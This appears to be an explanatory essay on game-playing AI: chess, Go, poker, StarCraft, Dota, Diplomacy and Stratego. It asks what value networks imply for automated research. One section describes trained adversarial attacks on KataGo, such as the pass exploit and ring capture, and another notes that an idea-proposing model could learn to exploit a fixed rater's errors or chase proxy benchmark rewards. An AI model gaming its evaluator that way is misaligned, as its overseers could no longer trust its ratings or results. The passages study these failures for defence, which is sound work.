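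The team also found that a smaller network solved 83.3% of puzzles when it learned the value of every legal move, but 65.7% when it learned only which move Stockfish preferred. Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of data, because labelling every move gives about 29 times as many examples. Researchers have no similar data, since they never find out how the experiments they decided against would have gone.

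Other chess networks are better at playing without search, particularly those of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a Leela network that recognises a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and finds the only move that draws. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4, a newer Leela network, used its policy alone to win all five games against a player rated above 2100. But the strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. These aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

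### Look-ahead and concepts inside the network

A network that plays without search might still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in Leela's policy network. They used tactical puzzles with one clearly best line, where a player has to consider future moves.

They first altered the network's internal activity one square at a time. Altering it on squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of current move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. They then trained a simple model to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

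This shows that look-ahead can arise in a network, but the puzzles required it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead varies greatly with the position. In some positions the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead and seemed to consider several lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles where the network in effect forgets the correct move, and concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. People's preference for familiar winning lines looks similar, though the causes may differ.

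Quick judgment and calculation are less separate than the comparison with Go suggests. A research value network might likewise need an internal model of how a project unfolds, beyond a list of features that successful projects share.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the time the network's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. This doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts to choose moves, but some human chess knowledge evidently reflects the game more than human habit.

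In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't already have, and chose positions that illustrated the candidates they found. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving similar ones. The group was small, and improvement on selected positions doesn't show that they would do better in tournaments. Still, the experiment suggests that experts can learn from a network's judgment as well as follow it, which would be valuable in research.

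### How much experience each learner needs

*The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* reports that players needed an average of 11,000 hours of practice to reach a rating of 2200, about master level. One player needed around 3,000 hours and another more than 23,000. An average player who spent all that time on one-hour games would have played 11,000 games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, or 4,000 times as many.

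The comparison is rough, because players also learn from books, coaches and other people's games, and AlphaZero became much stronger than any master. But Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 games, close to the master's total. Those with 7 million parameters or more overfit, even though the training data included Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move. With 100,000 games, they did not overfit.

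A scientist who finishes two projects a year for 25 years sees 50 results. If a network needed 4,000 times as many, it would have to learn from 200,000 finished projects. The actual ratio could well be different, and a language model that has already read the scientific literature might need far fewer. But learning from a few dozen projects, as scientists do, would be a different achievement from AlphaZero's.

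### When intuition deserves trust

Scientists may also learn little from those projects. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposite views of experts, tried to agree on when to believe them. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that available cues indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal".

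Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and in one large study experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers. Chess meets both because its rules don't change and every game ends in a result.

Much of a researcher's daily work comes fairly close to chess in how quickly and often it gives feedback. Someone who suspects a bug can often check within hours, and does so hundreds of times a year. Choosing a project, however, gives feedback only after months or years, and a failure can be hard to interpret. Researchers can also learn from colleagues' projects, but they often hear less about the failures.

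Kahneman and Klein list physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, but add that professionals are usually skilled at only some of their tasks. A physicist's good instincts about an experiment are therefore weak evidence of good instincts about which field to enter. Success with experiments may even make the physicist overconfident about choosing a field.

Feedback can also be plentiful and wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A senior scientist who assigns the best people and equipment to favourite projects may similarly help make his or her own predictions of success come true. A value network trained on that laboratory's records would learn to predict which projects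 the scientist favours.

People also feel sure of bad intuitions, so even the strongly confident raters behind the *TASTE* scores could be wrong.

A machine could be useful even where human intuition is weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. In another study, Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. A network trained on researchers' opinions might improve on those researchers for the same reason, although it would inherit any bias they shared.

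But such formulas need many similar cases, a reliably measurable outcome, and stable conditions. They suit personal loans well, since a borrower either repays or defaults and the bank has thousands of earlier loans to compare. A new line of research may have few close precedents, and its success can change which projects are worth doing next.

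## When superhuman Go networks are confidently wrong

A strong value network can give a high rating to a losing position. The first famous case came in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games, but in the fourth, Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that, according to a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and this estimate didn't collapse until move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

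Later programs do better in that position. AI Sensei, an analysis service for Go players, notes in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. But KataGo turned out to have a much worse flaw.

### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. This attacker learned from games and tree search, much as KataGo had, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It had access to the network's output for any position, but not to the network's weights, and used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies during its own search.

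The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team first trained it against an early version of KataGo. They switched to later versions as the attacker started to win, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules. In a sample of 250 of these games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The attack failed once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move, and a hand-written rule about when to pass blocked it completely.

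The team then trained another attacker against the patched program, this time using 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

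| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs.

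People can use the trick too. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, as an amateur player. He learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

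The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team points out that someone who wins 3.5% of games against the world's top player would normally be in the top 250. People have since used the ring trick to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

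### Three attempts at a repair

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in use. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers had started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with these rings. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

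For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained by self-play. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, while a transformer can connect distant points directly. The team estimates that the new network plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move.

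They then trained new attackers against each defended program and tested them with the defender running 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers won by capturing rings. The two kinds of extra training still made attacks harder. Against the program from the arms race, another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar drop for an attack on KataGo's December 2023 network, from 65% at 4,096 simulations to 27% at 65,536.

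Each defence that used extra training worked well against the attacks included in that training. The program from the arms race lost only a few percent of games to its earlier attackers, but it failed when a new attacker changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations no harder to deal with.

Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to rings. In their "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move.

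KataGo's developers have kept working on such weaknesses. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says, in a 2025 note on a small new network, that Go networks in general still have trouble with very large groups and races to capture. In October 2025, the developers added an experimental cache that applies what is found about a blind spot during a search to earlier positions. They have also released their own transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. But this is a vendor's claim about fights in general, and the experiment with the vision transformer is a good reason not to assume that it extends to circular groups. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists these groups among the program's difficulties.

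### Why the networks misjudge rings

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty, the last empty point next to it. Whether a ring of stones survives therefore depends partly on how many liberties it has. Wu, KataGo's designer, suspects that the network learned a shortcut for counting them.

One explanation, given in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. In a chain of stones, the count stops at the end and is correct. A ring has no end, so the count can go round again and include the same liberties twice. The network might then count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, and rate the group as quite safe.

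Wu's evidence is that the misjudgment disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if he leaves the rest of the fight intact. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. A few channels in one layer of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions altered the same channels. These results suggest that the network responds to the ring, but neither shows that it counts anything twice. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in his general account but had not confirmed it.

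A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests a test that uses eyes instead of liberties. Eyes are empty points that a group encloses, and a group with two of them is safe whatever surrounds it. If the network counts one eye twice, it should rate a doomed group as completely safe. Overcounted liberties give a less definite prediction, because even a group with many liberties can die.

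Wu originally thought convolutions might be partly to blame, since they pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The vision transformer's losses show that convolutions can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot doesn't exploit it. But they reach this view mostly by elimination and haven't tested a program trained in a fundamentally different way.

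The best-supported part of the explanation is that the networks' training games contain too few rings. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in less than 0.1% of games. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he says the faulty shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training does little to replace it. When KataGo began training on ring positions, its estimates for many of them changed dramatically within two months.

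But the arms race showed that more examples were not enough. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu says that rings come in an enormous number of tactical variations and that the network doesn't transfer enough of what it learned from ordinary fights. The gift attack also exploits a rare situation, since the rule against repeating positions almost never affects who wins. Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions don't change when he changes the rule.

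### Rare errors and top-rated ideas

These flaws probably matter little in ordinary play. Wu says a notable ring comes up in top professional games only once every few years. Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo after its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before their attack. KataGo is still reliable as a strong opponent and for analyzing normal games, with some exceptions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier report on KataGo's training, notes that fights across large parts of the board and some unusual shapes caused Go programs trouble even in ordinary games.

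If a laboratory uses a network to rate a long list of research ideas and picks the top-rated one, it unintentionally searches for the network's mistakes, even though no opponent is trying to find them. An idea can rank first because it is good or because the network overrates it, and the largest error is likely to be bigger on a longer list.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, all worth 0, and the network's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is about 0, but the highest is about 2.5. If the laboratory picks the idea with the highest estimate, it will expect a value of about 2.5 and get 0. With 1,000 ideas, the highest estimate would be about 3.2.

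Real ideas differ in value, so the network can still help. If the true values are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, then

expected true value = rating × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ and σ both equal to 1, the highest-rated of 100 ideas has a rating of about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8 on average. That's much better than picking at random, but half the rating is error. With a less accurate network, where σ is 2, the top rating rises to about 5.6 while the idea's expected value falls to about 1.1.

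A laboratory that knew τ and σ could use the formula to mark down its ratings. This wouldn't be enough if a research network had errors like KataGo's, which are usually small but occasionally enormous. In the earlier example, every idea is worth 0. If one idea in 1,000 falls into a blind spot that adds 5 to its rating, a list of 100 ideas has about a 10% chance of containing such an idea, and a list of 5,000 has a 99% chance. When the list does contain one, it will usually be rated highest. A laboratory that picks the top idea from a long list can therefore end up working on it because of an error that would rarely matter when rating a single idea.

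If a laboratory trains a language model to propose projects that a fixed value network rates highly, the model is in much the same position as the attacker that trained against a frozen KataGo, and it might well learn to produce overrated ideas. Checking the ratings with a second network would help only if that network made different mistakes. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had the same flaw as KataGo, even though other teams built them.

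### When search or a trial catches the error

Search corrects a bad estimate when it reaches positions that the network evaluates accurately. Wu describes the gift flaw as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring flaw. With a ring, the network can keep misevaluating the position until just before the capture, so averaging over thousands of earlier positions helps little. In research, a program could similarly simulate how a project would unfold. But if the same network evaluates the simulated results, its original error may survive however long the program searches.

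A trial experiment is better because it brings in evidence from outside the network. In the example with 100 worthless ideas, suppose a trial also has a standard error of 1, independent of the network's error. A trial of the top-rated idea will then give 0 on average, which is correct. If the laboratory tries its ten top-rated ideas and picks the one with the best result, it is selecting for errors again, and that result will average about 1.5. The laboratory would need a fresh trial of that idea to find out that it is worthless.

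A trial is much less useful if it shares the network's errors. For example, if the network learned from benchmark scores and the trial uses the same benchmark, both will favour ideas that raise the score without improving anything else. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the top-rated idea will get an average of 2.0 in its trial, which will seem to confirm the network's rating. A short trial can also miss a problem that appears only at full scale or after several years.

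When a trial exposes a mistake, the laboratory can add the result to the network's training data. This should gradually make the network's ratings more accurate for the ideas the laboratory is most likely to choose, but it won't reveal good ideas that went untested because the network rated them too low.

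## Poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy: value learning in harder games

The positions KataGo misjudged were fully visible to both players and had correct values, which the network had failed to learn. Poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy are harder in a different way, because each lacks something AlphaZero's method relied on. Researchers have still built strong programs for all four, usually by keeping some of the method and replacing the rest.

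### Why a poker position has no value of its own

Poker players can't see their opponents' cards. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem this creates with a modified game of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. One player chooses first, and the other then chooses without seeing the first player's choice.

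The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every reply is worth 0 on average:

- rock: 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0
- scissors: −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Against an opponent who always plays rock, though, paper is worth 1 and scissors is worth −2. The value of paper therefore depends on how the opponent plays.

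An AlphaZero-style search fails here. It would evaluate the position after each of the first player's three choices, find a value of 0 for all of them, and have no reason to mix them. If it always chose rock, an opponent could win a point per game by playing paper. The value of rock falls the more often a player chooses it, so a single number per position can't represent it.

In Go, a position's value depends only on what the players do next, but in poker it also depends on what they did earlier and what they would have done with other cards. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one and always bets the strong one. The other player has a hand in between, the pot contains two chips after the bet, and calling costs one. The value of calling depends on how often the opponent bets weak hands, even though the bet and the cards on the table stay the same. If the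 opponent bets every weak hand, calling is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 chips. If the opponent bets only half of them, the chance that a bet comes from a weak hand falls to a third, and calling is worth 0. If the opponent never bluffs, calling loses a chip.

### Attaching values to beliefs

The solution is to give the value network the players' beliefs as well as the visible state of the game. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player receives one card from a deck of 52. They describe a version in which only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then acts for them, using the probabilities they announced for the card they hold.

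After each action, everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card for each player. Nobody knows anything that the others don't, so the game has become one of perfect information. Its state consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state. If β is such a state, its value is

V(β) = Σ p(h | β) v(h),

where the sum runs over the possible hidden cards h, and v(h) is the expected return with those cards if both sides play an equilibrium strategy from there. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.) The version with the referee is strategically the same as the original, provided the players know each other's strategies.

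*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) draws a practical rule from this about a network's inputs. A network that receives only the public actions has no well-defined value to learn, while one that receives a player's private card evaluates a position that the opponent cannot respond to.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, was the first strong poker program to use a learned value network. The network takes the pot size, the public cards and the probability of every hand for both players. It returns a value for each hand that either player might hold.

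DeepStack normally looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and gets the values of later positions from the network. Those values depend on both players' strategies, so DeepStack has to work out the values and strategies together. It starts with a guess at the strategies, calculates the probability of each hand, gets values from the network, and shifts the strategies towards actions that would have done better. It repeats this about 1,000 times for most decisions, and the average of the later strategies comes close to an equilibrium.

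The team generated 10 million random situations from the second-to-last betting round and solved them approximately, which took more than 175 years of processor time. They trained a network on these solutions and used it to solve another million situations from the previous round. As in AlphaGo Zero, the values first became reliable near the end of the game.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players from 17 countries. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

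Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that had access to DeepStack's strategy and looked for the best immediate reply. This program had beaten earlier poker programs by more than three big blinds per hand, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It lost heavily to DeepStack, but it assumed there would be no further betting, so it was a much cruder attacker than the one that beat KataGo.

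Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's random training situations to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, gets its training situations from self-play and uses search during training, as AlphaZero does. In a smaller version of poker, a network they trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. This is good evidence that ReBeL has a real advantage over Kim, but he is only one player.

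In a real game, the program has to estimate its opponent's strategy, and a tiny error can lead to large losses. Suppose the program estimates that its opponent in the modified rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. Paper is then worth 0.0001 points, so a program that simply maximises value might play it every time and lose two points per game to an opponent who plays scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its calculation at a random step. It may still choose paper with certainty in one game, but over many games its choices have roughly the right frequencies.

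Other poker programs did not use a value network for beliefs. Libratus, which beat four professionals in January 2017, computed a strategy for a simplified game in advance and recalculated it near the end of each hand. Pluribus beat elite players in games with more than two players. Where its search stopped, it let each player choose from several ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand and used the expected result as the position's value.

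Research also involves hidden information, but most of it is about nature, and facts such as a material's strength don't depend on which experiments a laboratory chooses to run. A value network for research would therefore need the laboratory's beliefs as an input, but it could usually skip the hardest part of poker, which is working out how an opponent would respond to those beliefs.

### StarCraft and Dota without tree search

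In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act in real time and see only part of the map. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, which makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game and chooses each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Both numbers are far larger than in Go.

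Building a useful tree of continuations in such a game is impractical. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) notes that OpenAI's bots used neither search nor records of human games.

Without search, OpenAI Five needed another way to find out which actions were good. Its value function compared what happened after an action with what it had predicted beforehand. In the simplest form, the comparison is

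δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action, r is any reward received in between, and γ is slightly less than 1 and discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and training makes the action more likely. OpenAI Five combined many such comparisons over successive steps. The value function thus did most of its work during training, and the policy could choose actions in a match without it.

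DeepMind took advantage of this in AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. AlphaStar's policy received only what a player could see, but in training its value network received information about both sides. Berner and colleagues report that this improved AlphaStar's training, probably because it separates bad decisions from bad luck. If an attack runs into a hidden army, the value network's estimate already accounted for that army, so the whole loss isn't attributed to the attack. A value network trained on finished research projects could similarly receive facts that emerged only later, as long as the policy that chooses experiments didn't receive them.

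DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games. During later training, it gave the program statistics from human replays, such as the order in which players construct buildings. This helped AlphaStar deal with the vast number of possible plans, most of which are hopeless.

AlphaStar also needed better opponents than its latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program trained against a copy that always plays rock will switch to paper, the next version will switch to scissors, and the one after that will return to rock. Each version beats the last without being any better overall. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of many agents, some of which learned to beat particular other agents, so an agent with an old weakness was more likely to face an opponent that exploited it. AlphaStar reached a professional level, although OpenAI (2019) pointed out that by April 2019 it had lost its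 live match against a professional.

### What OpenAI Five needed to learn

OpenAI Five used simpler self-play than AlphaStar. It played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. By OpenAI's count, it gained about 45,000 years of experience over ten months.

Even with this much play, learning would have been hard if wins had been the only reward. The discount γ sets a horizon H, and a reward t seconds away counts for roughly e^(−t/H) of its full value. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away would count for about 0.0000003 of a win now. OpenAI eventually extended the horizon to 840 seconds, but the same win would still have counted for only about 4%.

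Berner and colleagues therefore added rewards and penalties for smaller events, such as gathering resources or losing a hero. They chose these at the start from their own knowledge of the game, made only minor changes later, and say the additions were important for successful training. These rewards changed what the program was trained to achieve, unlike KataGo's extra prediction targets, and the team thinks they probably influenced its style of play. An automated researcher rewarded for benchmark gains might likewise start to pursue them for their own sake.

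In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, in two straight games. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided which items the program bought. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned. The 42 losses came from only 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. A few days of public play is a useful test for weaknesses, but it can miss some, since people had been using KataGo for years before anyone trained an attacker against it.

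OpenAI Five's designers also used its estimated chance of winning to choose heroes. They calculated this for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams, then picked the hero that left the program best off after the opponents' strongest reply. The program gave a low rating to Earthshaker, a hero that people consider stronger. During training, it had struggled with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities. The low rating was reasonable for a team that the program would control, but it would have been poor advice for a human team. A laboratory that borrows another laboratory's estimates of which methods work could be misled in the same way.

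Dota's rules also changed during training, as its publisher released new versions. OpenAI carried the existing network over to each new version, because starting again about every two weeks would have cost too much. The team later trained a fresh network on the final version, using about 20% of the original computation, and it won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five. The old network had kept its skill through each change but stopped improving at a lower level than the new one.

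The training data quickly lost its usefulness, which is the most discouraging result for research. In tests on early training, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the program from becoming competent. Data from a version of the network only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning considerably. A laboratory would need one of the other learning methods that tolerate old data better, because its records are few and come from people who have since changed how they work.

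### Diplomacy and the habits of other players

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and rarely get far without one another's help. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further through self-play. Both the imitator and the self-play version beat popular rule-based programs.

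*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely from self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, however, a single DORA agent among agents trained on human data did no better than average, and a single agent trained on human data lost badly among DORA agents. DORA had evidently learned to play well, but with different conventions from those in human play.

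In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee doesn't hold with more players or shared interests. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who learned one would be dangerous in a country that uses the other. A program can't find out through self-play which equilibrium people use.

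To fix this, researchers added a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make. The program maximises

expected value − λ × KL(π ‖ h),

where π is its own policy, h is a network that imitates people, KL measures how far π departs from h, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the values of the moves are fixed, the best policy gives each move a a probability proportional to h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected value. Suppose there are three moves, and people almost never make the one with the highest value.

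| Move | Human probability | Expected value | Program's probability, λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual move | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | under 0.001 |
| Common alternative | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.002 |
| Strange move | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.998 |

With a large penalty, the program plays much as people do. With a small penalty, it nearly always makes the strange move, whose high value may depend on the other players responding as copies of the program would. With a moderate penalty, it usually chooses the better of the two familiar moves.

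*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work in which this kind of planning predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the full game with negotiation, used a similar penalty in its planning and a language model to talk to the other players.

The penalty also stops the agent from ever playing a move that the imitation network gives zero probability, however valuable the move is. Silver and Sutton object to human ratings in research for much the same reason. But ignoring colleagues' habits is also a problem for a researcher, because a result often matters only if other people build on it. An agent trained among copies of itself could learn to favour projects that only its copies would take up.

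OpenAI Five had trained only through self-play, yet OpenAI found that it could play on a team with people, and testers said they felt supported by it. The evidence for this was mostly players' impressions. Dota teammates all want the same result, which probably makes them easier to work with than Diplomacy's temporary allies.

### Stratego and a cheaper method

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are 1,326 possible hands in hold'em but more than 10³³ possible arrangements in Stratego, too many for a value network to take a probability for each as input.

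DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used almost no test-time search and learned from about 5.5 billion games of self-play. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website, but *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that its opponents there were well below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

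Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

Ataraxos learns a policy and a value function from self-play. To keep the policy from cycling between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, training pulls it towards random play and limits how far each update can move it. Both the pull and the size of the updates shrink as training continues. A second network then learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, which is possible because their identities are known in self-play games.

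To choose a move, Ataraxos uses this second network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces. It plays each candidate move forward up to 40 turns from those arrangements and averages the value network's estimates of the resulting positions. It then shifts its original policy moderately towards the moves with higher averages and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

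| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that guesses hidden pieces without the trained network | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the policy network | 1,733 |

The last version is far worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the search exploits peculiarities of the policy network it uses to simulate both players, and other opponents don't share these peculiarities. A laboratory that simulates its rivals or colleagues with one model could run into the same problem, and more computing time wouldn't necessarily help.

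Ataraxos's full search added only 123 Elo points, compared with more than 2,000 for AlphaGo Zero's. Elo ratings can understate differences in Stratego because good players have to randomise, and Ataraxos's search is designed to improve the policy only once. Still, most of its strength came from the policy network's quick judgment. In Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the policy network alone won a 50-game series against each of three leading players, including Niemeijer.

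Sokota and colleagues also used the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With three players, it scored an average of 24.86 out of 25, a new record. But its teammates were copies of itself, so the result doesn't show that it could cooperate with people.

### What survived of AlphaZero's method, and the data it took

| Program | What it kept | What replaced the rest | Experience or data |
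|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Lookahead with a value network | Values for beliefs, random training situations | 11 million solved situations for its two main networks |
| ReBeL | Self-play, search and a value network | Values for beliefs, a search for equilibrium strategies | Self-play on up to 1,024 graphics processors |
| AlphaStar | A policy network and a value network | Human games and a league | Human replays and league games |
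| OpenAI Five | Self-play and a value network | Extra rewards in place of search | About 45,000 years of play |
| Cicero and related programs | Planning with learned values | A penalty for departing from human play | Human games; Paquette and colleagues had over 150,000 |
| Ataraxos | Self-play, search and a value network | A network that guesses hidden pieces, limits on each update | 163 million games |

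OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 500 million games of Dota, assuming 45 minutes per game, compared with AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. But harder games don't always need more data. In Stratego, Ataraxos became much stronger than DeepNash after training on about a thirtieth as many games. Sokota and colleagues put Ataraxos's training cost at under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

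Every program in the table could learn from clear results, and none had to wait for events in the physical world. Ataraxos trained on a simulator designed for about 10 million board updates per second. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to be practical for many other decisions, but only where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator, and most research questions don't have one.

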